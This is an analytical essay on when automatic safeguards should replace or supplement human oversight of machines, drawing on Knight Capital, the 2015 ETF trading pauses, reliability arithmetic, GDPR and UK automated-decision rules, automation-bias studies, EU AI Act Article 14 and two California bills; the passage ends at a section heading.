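Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Senior staff then saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the firm's limits, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy. The system stayed connected to the market while the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too.

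Knight's staff could have disconnected the system and had longer than ONR's half hour to do it, but they did not accurately understand the problem and had no instructions on when to disconnect. An automatic limit would have needed neither. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm had bought or sold short about $6.65 billion in shares. At a steady rate, that is almost $150 million a minute, enough to pass the account's limit in less than a second.

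The SEC already required such a control. Its market access rule, which took effect in 2011, requires brokers to have automatic checks that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look mistaken or duplicated. Knight's reviewers had concluded that the firm complied, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned, which a safety case for the software would have had to address.

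The European Union also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill function*, which can immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders. It is a useful backup, but as with the stop button in the EU's AI Act, someone still has to decide to use it, and a firm as confused as Knight might have done so 40 minutes too late.

### When the pauses caused trouble

An automatic stop can also do harm when it works as designed. On 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply when the market opened, and the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and normally trade close to the basket's value. Dealers keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

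That morning, some of the shares the funds held had not started trading and others had paused, so dealers could not tell what the funds were worth. Many dealers offered much lower prices or stopped bidding. The prices of some funds then fell far below the value of their holdings, which triggered more pauses. Pauses also held back some prices that were recovering. The S&P 500 fell only about 5%, too little to pause the whole market.

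The bands apply to each share separately, but a fund's price depends on all the shares it holds. Pausing one share for five minutes does little damage, but when hundreds were paused, traders lost the information they needed to set sensible prices. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause and how they set the next band.

### How much safer an automatic switch is

The benefit of a safeguard depends on how often it has to act and how often it fails when it does:

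$$\text{harm rate} = \text{demand rate} \times P(\text{failure on demand})$$

Suppose a plant gets into a dangerous condition once a year. A switch that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed allows harm once in 1,000 years on average. A person who catches 90% of the dangerous conditions allows harm once in 10 years on average. To match the switch, the person would have to catch 99.9% of them, even though they occur only once a year and without warning.

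How often the switch is needed matters as much as how reliable it is. The three nuclear regulators describe an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The system plays no part in protecting the reactor, but if the turbine stops unexpectedly more often, the reactor has to trip more often too. If demands on the switch rose from one to five a year, the same switch would allow harm once in 200 years.

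The company also needs evidence for the figure of one failure in 1,000. To show it with 95% confidence, the company would have to run about 3,000 tests of the switch without a failure. This is practical for a switch with one narrow job, because engineers can feed it simulated faults on a test bench. The same method would not work for an operator, who would soon learn to expect the fault. ONR highly recommends statistical testing for computer-based safety systems.

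The calculation assumes that the event that creates the danger does not also disable the switch. Suppose that one dangerous event in 100 does disable it, perhaps because of a flood. The chance of failure on demand is then

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.011$$

and harm occurs about once in 91 years, even though the switch has passed every test. Something similar happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. An earthquake tripped the three running reactors as intended, but less than an hour later the resulting tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment that the cooling systems needed. All three cores melted.

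Shared causes of failure also make the vote among the four sets of sensors less reliable. If 5% of each set's failures come from a fault common to all four, such as a software error, the chance that the reactor fails to trip is at least 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. That is more than 100 times the earlier estimate, and adding a fifth identical set would hardly reduce it. ONR makes the same point about duplicate equipment in its draft principles and recommends diversity instead. Designers can have the system detect the same reactor fault through different measurements, such as pressure and temperature, or add a second protection system that uses different technology.

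If a company counts the operator as an extra safeguard, its claim of harm only once in 10,000 years would be right only if the operator missed no more dangers than usual when the switch failed. The operator adds much less protection if the operator and the switch depend on the same faulty sensor, or if the operator has stopped paying attention because the switch always works.

### When an automatic stop is enough

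An automatic stop is a good substitute for human control when engineers can measure the boundary of safe operation, the measurement is a reliable sign of danger, and stopping at that boundary is safe. Reactor pressure is usually a reliable sign, and so is a fund's price, but in August 2015 fund prices partly reflected the trading pauses themselves.

Whether a machine can stop safely depends on what happens around it. A reactor needs working pumps after it shuts down, and a paused share needs most other shares to still be trading. An inspector should ask what has to keep running after the stop, and what happens if many machines stop together. For example, twenty ore trucks that brake at once could block an ambulance, even though one truck braking on a level road is harmless.

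If the company has good answers, a law that requires a human decision before the stop makes people less safe. People should be able to trigger the stop early, but not cancel it while the danger signal continues.

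## Data protection rules: when a person must be able to change a decision

Nuclear regulators worry that people will cancel a machine's correct decision. Data protection law addresses the opposite danger, that a machine will make an important decision about someone and nobody will be able to change it. Data protection lawmakers and regulators have therefore had to work out how to distinguish a person who takes part in a decision from one who merely approves it. Any law that requires human control of a machine needs to make the same distinction.

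The rules cover significant decisions about individuals that an organisation makes from their personal data, such as refusing a loan, rejecting a job application or stopping a benefit. They do not cover the motion of a vehicle or machine. Data protection law applies when a taxi company's software suspends a driver's account, but road safety law applies when the same company's driverless car fails to brake. The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight also excludes robotics, although it uses examples from cars and aircraft to show how people behave when they supervise a machine.

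### The EU's general ban

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind its Article 22 to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. Article 22 applies to decisions about a person that are based "solely on automated processing" and that change the person's legal position or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit changes a legal position. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the GDPR's examples of a similarly significant effect.

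Most of the difficulty lies in the word "solely". In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", so a company cannot escape the rule by having a clerk approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an alarm's software would in effect be making the decision if a control room operator did whatever the alarm indicated.

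The authorities read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Even under these exceptions, an organisation may use sensitive data, such as health data, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

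The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the rule and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October 2026 notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' reviews were too low, and closed them permanently if the poor reviews continued. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

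The European Commission tried to change the ban in Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The digital rights group EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus*, welcomed a draft compromise among member states that no longer contained the change. The member states announced their agreed position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that three-way negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission come next. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

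### Permission with safeguards in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone, provided they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A ban with exceptions remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

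Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement. Regulations could clarify the rule, but a government could also use them to declare a weak check sufficient.

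The Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Apparently, an officer could meet this standard by having the opportunity, even without ever using it. Safety regulators have good reason not to copy this standard, because it would treat a system as under human control if its control room had a stop button that nobody had time to press.

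### What counts as meaningful involvement

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May. The guidance was still not final in mid-November, when the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), listed guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

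In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO asks whether someone has "real influence" over a decision before it takes effect, and whether they have the authority, freedom and competence to change it. The test covers most of what an operator needs to intervene in a machine's operation. It has no explicit time requirement, but a person cannot have real influence over a decision without enough time to understand it.

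The draft also separates human *involvement* from human *intervention*. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision, and intervention happens afterwards, when the person affected asks someone to review it. The reviewer needs suitable training, the original data and the power to change the result. If reviewers often change results, the system itself may have a problem. In safety engineering, "intervention" usually means stopping a machine before it does harm, but here it is closer to an appeal. A law on driverless vehicles that used the word in this sense could give pedestrians a right to complain afterwards without requiring that anyone be able to stop the vehicle.

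A decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside Articles 22A to 22D, so the rights in those articles do not apply to it. A company that adds a person to the process no longer has to offer the safeguards, and the company itself first judges whether that person's role is meaningful. The American privacy group EPIC told the ICO that this leaves a "massive loophole", in which a person presses a button while the machine makes all the meaningful decisions. Just pressing a button fails the ICO's test because it is not real influence, but applying the test requires someone to find out what the person does.

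Companies' own accounts do not settle that. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's effects, reports that 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data said they made automated decisions in 2024, as did 10% of large ones. Many others describe their systems as "decision support" because a person stays involved. In another survey, 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking.

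A high rate of agreement does not show that the checking is a formality either. The EDPS cites an outside audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate could come from officers who corrected every error the system made, or from officers who departed from its recommendations at random and so added nothing. To tell which, an inspector would have to count how often officers noticed when the system was wrong.

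### Mistaken assumptions about supervisors

The EDPS argues that companies and regulators expect too much of real-time supervision. They may assume, for example, that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, but it can do so only if it recognises that a case is unusual and its designers have given it a way to hand the case over. Babylon Health's symptom checker, which was part of a service for patients of the UK's National Health Service, sometimes missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. The EDPS recommends guardrails that stop a system or change its actions outside the conditions it can handle. In the terms used for the mine truck, the system needs an operational design domain and an automatic response when it leaves that domain.

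Assuming that overrides work is equally risky, because an operator may see the relevant information too late or have slow or confusing controls. The EDPS also cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots struggled to override an automatic system before two fatal crashes.

A company may also rely on human review to make up for a bad system. IBM designed Watson for Oncology to recommend cancer treatments, and some of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect. The EDPS reports that the system's providers relied on cancer specialists to catch the errors, but that many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it with confidence. A company that trusts doctors to catch errors can also test its system less thoroughly, leaving them to look for errors that the company should have found.

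Giving a person the final decision does not ensure that they will question the system's recommendation. Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to estimate whether a suspect would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants the organisation to presume that the system is acting alone and to supervise it accordingly. A safety regulator could adopt this presumption almost unchanged. A company that wanted to count an operator as a safeguard would have to show that the operator catches errors. Until then, it would have to supply the evidence expected of a fully automatic machine.

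The EDPS adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight (power, information, freedom to act and the right intentions), but puts much of the duty to meet them on the organisation. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, shows how an employer can undermine the fourth condition. Staff could in theory have overridden the automated notices, but managers set them targets for the number issued, and many processed notices without proper review.

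### Two experiments on supervision

The EDPS describes an experiment, published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). An AI system suggested a category for each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammograms. When a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The image itself gave them the independent source of information that McDermid asks for, but it was not enough to protect them from automation bias.

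This does not mean that radiologists do worse with AI overall. Suppose that they classify 80% of images correctly alone, 95% with a correct suggestion and 40% with a wrong one. If a fraction $p$ of the suggestions are correct, their accuracy with the system is

$$0.95p + 0.40(1 - p)$$

which exceeds 80% once $p$ is above about 73%. With a system that is right 90% of the time, they would classify 89.5% of images correctly. A hospital could reasonably buy that system. But it could not claim that its radiologists catch 80% of the system's errors, because they would catch only 40%. A safety case that relies on a human supervisor needs the second figure, and the company can obtain it only by testing people with wrong outputs.

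Explanations do not always help the person supervising a system. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, which the EDPS also cites, a machine recommended antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. When its recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. A simple explanation may still help patients or loan applicants contest a decision, since they already have a reason to doubt it.

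The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran field experiments with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals to study how people respond to biased recommendations. According to the EDPS, some of the professionals received recommendations from an AI system and others did not. The researchers used two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

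The JRC's result may not fully apply to physical danger. People disagree about what is fair, and a supervisor who would accept an unfair loan decision might still stop a truck that was about to hit someone. But many safety decisions are less clear-cut. An operator who sees an ambiguous warning, and knows that a shutdown will lose the company a day's production, faces similar pressure to a lending officer. The experiment suggests that the operator may give in to that pressure even without an order from a manager.

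### A system that needs frequent rescue

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) turned its paper into a list of practical controls, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a formal test of compliance. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the EDPS says the organisation should not put it into use "until those risks have been properly mitigated".

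This is a sound rule, but it leaves little room for human supervision. A system that fails often is not fit for use, and Bainbridge warned that one that hardly ever fails gives its supervisor little practice and little reason to pay attention. People are most useful as a safeguard when failures are tolerably rare but still frequent enough to keep them alert. Companies can widen that range by giving supervisors artificial practice. The checklist includes simulated anomalies, with records of how quickly and accurately operators respond, and periodic tests of how well they decide without the machine.

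Baggage screening already uses a version of this. Threat Image Projection adds realistic images of fictional threats to X-ray scans at unpredictable times and tells screeners at once whether they caught or missed each one. This trains and tests screeners during their ordinary work, which partly overcomes the difficulty of testing a person as thoroughly as an automatic switch. The results may still overstate how well people would handle a rare failure, because someone who sees a false threat every day expects threats and may do better than someone waiting for a real failure that comes once in ten years. The method also requires a task in which false alarms are harmless. Baggage screening meets this condition, but motorway driving does not, because projecting an imaginary pedestrian in front of a driver would be dangerous.

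Several other controls on the checklist would suit a control room. Operators have authority to halt the whole system, without risk of punishment, if they suspect a wider fault. They have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while supervising. The organisation measures their average reaction time, which a safety engineer could use in the time budget. For decisions with serious effects, more than one person checks independently, but this takes longer and so doesn't help when even one person is too slow.

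### When nobody can review the decision in advance

If nobody can check each decision before it takes effect, data protection law offers remedies afterwards. The person affected can ask for an explanation of their own case. The ICO wants this to cover the factors that contributed to the decision rather than just repeat a general privacy notice. The person can then add information the organisation missed, contest the result and have someone review it. Under the draft guidance, the organisation must act on the request without undue delay and within a month, or three months if the case is complex.

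Parliament has set even weaker rules for the police. They may make a significant decision automatically, without the usual safeguards, when necessary, for example to protect public security or avoid prejudicing an investigation. Someone must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement. As in a reactor trip, the system acts first and a person reviews the decision afterwards, but here the action may be against an individual.

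Organisations can also review a sample of decisions. The EDPS suggests checking a larger share of cases when the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. Sampling can reveal patterns that individual complaints would not, but it doesn't help people whose cases are not selected. The ICO therefore does not accept spot checks as a substitute for the right to human intervention, which the person affected must be able to use on their own initiative. If the sample reveals a serious fault, managers can suspend the system to prevent further wrong decisions.

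These remedies work well when the organisation can reverse what it did. A bank can grant a loan a month late, and Uber can reopen a driver's account and pay the lost earnings. Even then the repair may be incomplete, because someone else may have bought the house the loan was for. The EDPS points out that when a system wrongly identifies someone as a suspect, that person may spend time under arrest before an officer releases them. After a physical injury, the reviewer can correct the record and the company can pay compensation, but neither restores a lost limb. Review after an injury can protect only the next person, so a regulator should not accept it in place of a safeguard that acts before the harm.

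### Automated emergency triage

Some decisions about individuals are a matter of life and death. Suppose an English ambulance service uses software to rank 1,000 emergency calls a day, based on what the caller says and the patient's medical record. The service sends an ambulance immediately to patients whose lives seem to be in danger. The others may wait up to an hour.

Each ranking is a decision about a person, and a long wait almost certainly has a significant effect on them. Because the software uses health data, Article 22B of the UK's rules forbids the service from fully automating the decision unless one of two conditions applies. The first, explicit consent, is impractical because an unconscious patient cannot give it and the caller may be a stranger. The service would therefore need to meet the second, by showing that a law requires or authorises the automated decision and that it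 serves a substantial public interest. If it cannot, someone must be meaningfully involved in every ranking, even when there is no time. This includes the decision to send an ambulance at once, because Article 22A covers helpful decisions as well as harmful ones, unlike the equivalent rule for the police, which covers only adverse decisions.

The safety question is whether that involvement helps patients. If a nurse needs 90 seconds to check a ranking and the service receives 120 calls in its busiest hour, checking them all takes 180 minutes of work, or three nurses working without a break. The service could hire them, so human control is feasible on an ordinary day, and a shortage of staff does not justify going without it. But after a train crash, 60 calls might arrive in ten minutes. The three nurses would need half an hour to check them, and the last caller would wait about 20 minutes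 for a ranking that the software produced in a second.

A better arrangement is to let the software send an ambulance immediately, without waiting for a nurse, when it detects a threat to life, and to have nurses check the calls it ranks lower. Those calls may not be safe to leave for the full hour that their ranking allows, because the ranking itself may be wrong. A patient whose heart attack was classified as indigestion may have only minutes. Nurses should therefore start with the calls for which the software's confidence is lowest, and the service needs separate evidence of how often the software is wrong when its confidence is high. The drawback is that when ambulances are scarce, each one sent needlessly is unavailable to someone else.

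Suppose a defect makes the software rank one call in 2,000 too low and the nurses miss these cases, so that one patient is affected every two days. If reviewers later check a random 10% of the records, they will see the first such case after 20 days on average, when ten patients will have been affected. If the service had ambulance crews report every patient they found in worse condition than the ranking implied, it might notice a pattern within a week, after three or four patients. A patient's family could also ask for a review, but under the ICO's draft they might wait a month for the answer, while the software ranked about 15 more people too low.

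Once managers know about the defect, they can suspend the software, but nurses will then have to rank incoming calls from the beginning. If each call takes a nurse four minutes, the busiest hour will require eight nurses. A service that has kept only the three who check the software cannot safely turn it off, even though it has the authority to do so.

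## The EU AI Act and California's bill on critical infrastructure

In the EU, software like the ambulance service's would also come under the AI Act, a 2024 law whose most detailed requirements apply to *high-risk* AI systems. Software that ranks emergency calls is high-risk, and Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of most such systems. No company has to comply with Article 14 yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028.

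California's legislature considered two bills with a stricter rule than the EU AI Act's. They would have required a person to approve an AI system's actions in critical infrastructure before those actions took effect. Neither bill became law. Lawmakers in both the EU and California had to decide what to do about machines that must act before anyone could approve or stop them.

### What Article 14 requires

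Article 14 puts the main duty on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

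The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and where it is used. The provider can build them into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

The Act also lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene or press a "stop" button that halts the system in a safe state. Human oversight under the Act therefore includes operational control, at least where that is appropriate and proportionate.

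A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles cover the overseer's knowledge, skill, means of intervening and authority to do so. Article 14 does not mention whether the overseer has enough time to intervene.

### A relay that nobody can override

The electricity grid is a good test of Article 14, because some of its safety equipment works far too fast for people to intervene. When a tree falls on a high-voltage line and causes a short circuit, a *protective relay* detects the surge of current and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. Most relays follow fixed rules and are not AI, but a company could sell one that has learned from recorded faults to distinguish a short circuit from a harmless surge. That relay would be a safety component in the supply of electricity, which the Act lists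 as a high-risk use.

Suppose also that nearby generators will fall out of step with the rest of the grid, and perhaps start a blackout, unless the breaker disconnects the line within 150 milliseconds. The relay takes 20 milliseconds to detect the fault and the breaker takes 50 to open. That leaves

$$150 - 20 - 50 = 80 \text{ milliseconds}$$

for a person to notice an alarm, understand it, decide and press a button. Just reacting to a light takes about 200.

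On a strict reading of Article 14, the company cannot sell this relay, because people must be able to override its output in any particular situation, and this situation is over before they know about it. The words "when technically feasible" don't help the company much, because they qualify only the measures it builds into the relay, not its duty to make effective oversight possible.

A more flexible reading relies on the words "as appropriate and proportionate", which qualify the whole list of abilities, including the override and the stop button. An override that nobody could use in time is hardly appropriate. Grid staff could still oversee the relay by checking its decisions against recordings of each fault and replacing it if it made mistakes. The period "in which they are in use" could mean the years the relay spends on the grid, rather than the 70 milliseconds it takes to clear a fault.

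Other parts of the Act support the flexible reading. Article 15 allows providers to make a system robust through backups and "fail-safe plans". Article 7 requires the European Commission to consider how far people can override a system when deciding whether to add its use to the high-risk list. Legislators therefore seem to have expected some high-risk systems to be harder to override than others.

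The flexible reading is more convincing. It would be odd for legislators to include safety components for electricity supply in the high-risk list and then use Article 14 to ban all those that act too fast for a person to intervene. It would also be odd if a provider could leave out the override without replacing it, since Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, test the system against thresholds set in advance, and bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. A provider that considers an override inappropriate should therefore have to show that another safeguard controls the risk, such as a conventional relay that disconnects the line if the AI relay fails to. The Act does not state this condition explicitly, but the Commission could do so in the guidelines it has to issue on applying Article 14.

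Even on the flexible reading, human oversight can correct only some of the relay's errors. If the relay disconnects a healthy line, a controller can usually reverse the output by reconnecting it, but nobody can act in time when the relay misses a short circuit. A stop button does not help either, because switching off the relay leaves the line unprotected unless another relay takes over.

### Products left to other laws

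Article 14 does not apply directly to most of the machines people think of as autonomous. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. AI safety components in Section A products must meet the high-risk requirements directly if the product needs an independent safety assessment. For Section B products, the Commission must take those requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules under the sector's own law. This duty is weaker because the Commission could consider requiring a human override and decide against it.

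| AI systems | Does Article 14 apply? | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water; software that ranks emergency calls | Yes, directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of medical devices, lifts, toys and other Section A products | Yes, directly, but the Commission can limit it | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of cars, tractors, trains, aircraft, marine equipment and machinery (Section B) | Only through sector rules | Depends on the sector |
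| Systems solely for military, defence or national security purposes | No | None |

It can seem strange that Article 14 will apply to an AI system that keeps traffic lights from causing collisions, but not directly to a driverless car.

Some medical devices are as hard to override as the relay. An implanted defibrillator that uses AI to recognise a dangerous heart rhythm must act within seconds, when the patient may be unconscious and no doctor is present. Article 14 will apply to such devices, but perhaps not in full. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements for Section A products on the grounds that the law already covering those products protects people at least as well.

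### The 2026 amendments

Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, moved it to Section B. The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the delay allows time to prepare technical standards and other support, and the move reduces overlap between laws. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add AI requirements for high-risk safety components to the machinery rules so that people keep an equivalent level of protection.

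There is a reasonable case for both changes. Without standards, a company may not know how to show that it complies, and an inspector may not know what to check. A manufacturer that must already prove a machine safe under one law gains little from proving it again under another.

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is also more specific than Article 14. It is due to apply from January 2027 and covers mobile machines that work without an operator in constant control. Such a machine must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry sensors that detect people and obstacles. Where relevant, it must also have a "supervisory function" that lets a person at a distance receive warnings and stop the machine, restart it or send it to a safe position. The supervisor can give these commands only while they can see the machine's working area, directly or through a camera. The machine must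 not operate if the supervisory function is not working. A machine that learns must stay within its defined task and area of movement.

These rules would suit the driverless ore truck. The truck's sensors would handle a worker who steps into the road, and the supervisor would handle problems that leave time to think, such as a truck that keeps braking for no reason. But if the supervisor's radio link failed while a loaded truck was climbing the steep ramp, a simple rule to stop at once could make the truck roll back. The ban on operating without supervision therefore has to allow the truck to drive to the parking bay.

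EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with eight other organisations, opposes the changes. EDRi argues that machinery law may handle product safety but does not cover the full range of risks from AI, such as opaque decisions, worker monitoring and poor human oversight. It also objects that protection will now depend on standards and rules that nobody has written yet. This criticism is only partly convincing for physical safety, because the Machinery Regulation already requires protective devices and a way to stop the machine remotely. It is stronger for the treatment of workers, which a remote stop does not improve.

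EDRi's objection to the delay is harder to answer. The high-risk rules will generally apply to a system put on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly, so companies have a reason to sell early. A company that put the AI relay on the market in November 2027 might never have to comply with Article 14, although the relay could stay on the grid for twenty years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

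The amendments also narrowed the term "safety component". It no longer covers systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, efficiency, performance optimisation or quality control. A system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. EDRi accepts that this is an important safeguard but expects companies to describe risky systems as optimisation tools.

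Suppose the mine buys software that sets the trucks' speeds to move as much ore as possible. A truck travelling at 36 km/h needs 30 metres to stop, but if the software wrongly sets its speed to 50 km/h, it needs more than 50 metres and will hit a worker who steps out 40 metres ahead. The software is therefore a safety component. The braking calculation makes this clear, but the seller, who classifies the software first, has little reason to do it and may call the software optimisation.

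### California's two bills

In 2025 California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 833, which would have required human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, but an Assembly committee held it back on 13 August 2026, and it did not become law (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025). The bill covered only state agencies, so it would not have bound the private companies that own most of California's power lines.

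Under the final text, a person had to monitor each covered AI system in real time and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out. If the agency's oversight staff decided that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, the agency could instead review the system's actions periodically. This exception was meant to let each agency adapt the oversight to its circumstances, according to *SB 833* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

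Suppose a state agency installed the AI relay at one of its hydroelectric plants. If a controller took five seconds to approve the disconnection, the short circuit would last 5.07 seconds instead of 0.07. The heat released in the line is $I^2Rt$, where $I$ is the current, $R$ the resistance and $t$ the time. At the same current, the line would absorb about 70 times as much heat, and the generators would have fallen out of step long before the controller finished. Under the exception, the agency's staff could let the relay act alone. An earlier draft exempted only existing systems that a pause would destabilise, so it would in effect have banned a new AI relay.

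The exception prevents an absurd result, but it depends on the wrong test. It should depend on whether a person has time to help, because approval can be disruptive even when there is plenty of time. An AI system that plans next week's releases from a reservoir could easily wait a day for approval. Yet the agency's own staff would decide whether the wait was substantially disruptive, and if the agency was understaffed, they might say it was.

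The bill also required too little in place of approval. The agency had to assess the system's performance and risks every year, but it did not have to install a backup relay, limit the conditions in which the system operated or prove it safe before first use. A yearly assessment would find a defect only after the relay had missed a fault or disconnected a healthy line. The exception did not cover real-time monitoring, so someone would still have had to watch the relay, although they could do nothing about a fault that was over in 70 milliseconds.

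McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011, which covered electricity and gas utilities. The original bill banned them from using a high-risk automated system unless a person approved each outcome. A staff analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, *SB 1011* (2026), pointed out that the ban would cover ordinary equipment with no AI in it. An automatic recloser, for example, cuts the power when it detects a fault on a line and restores it if the fault was temporary. An automatic shut-off valve can stop the flow of gas after an earthquake. The bill might have stopped utilities from using either device, and so caused some of the fires and injuries that these devices prevent.

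The Senate then limited the bill to AI models and left the details to the state's utilities commission. One version listed what human reviewers would need: relevant expertise, enough information and time, the authority to reject an output without repercussions, and a workflow that made rejection practical. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) shows that amendments on 18 May removed this list. A staff analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 1011*, noted that giving the commission more flexibility could reduce the state's costs.

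Removing the list was a mistake. The list covered most of what a person needs to intervene, including time, which Article 14 omits. Anyone who applied it to the relay would have found that no reviewer could qualify, and would have had to look for another safeguard. McNerney had the bill moved to the Senate's inactive file ten days after the amendments, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

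### Green's alternative to human oversight

Better drafting would not resolve Ben Green's objections to policies that require human oversight. His 2022 critique, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 of them. His warning about flawed algorithms and misplaced blame implies that such a policy may leave the public worse off than having no policy.

Green would replace human oversight with *institutional oversight* as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

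Under this system, the agency with the hydroelectric plant could not let its own staff waive human approval. It would have to publish evidence of how often the relay missed faults, admit that no controller could correct a miss in time, and persuade people outside the agency that the relay was still worth using. Like McDermid's proposal, Green's requires proof before deployment. McDermid mainly asks whether the system is safe enough, while Green also asks whether the agency should use an algorithm for this purpose at all. Both proposals depend on reviewers who understand the machine, and approvals under either can go out of date.

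One reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns officials who use algorithms to make decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. This evidence, like the experiments on recruitment and lending, may not apply to obvious physical danger, so it does not show that stop buttons are useless where people have time to press them.

Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that Article 14 is only one of several requirements. A provider must also manage risks, test the system and meet accuracy standards, so it should not be able to excuse a bad system by adding a human overseer. This defense works if authorities enforce the other requirements, but not if they accept a weak test result because someone will be watching.

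### How human-in-the-loop designs fail

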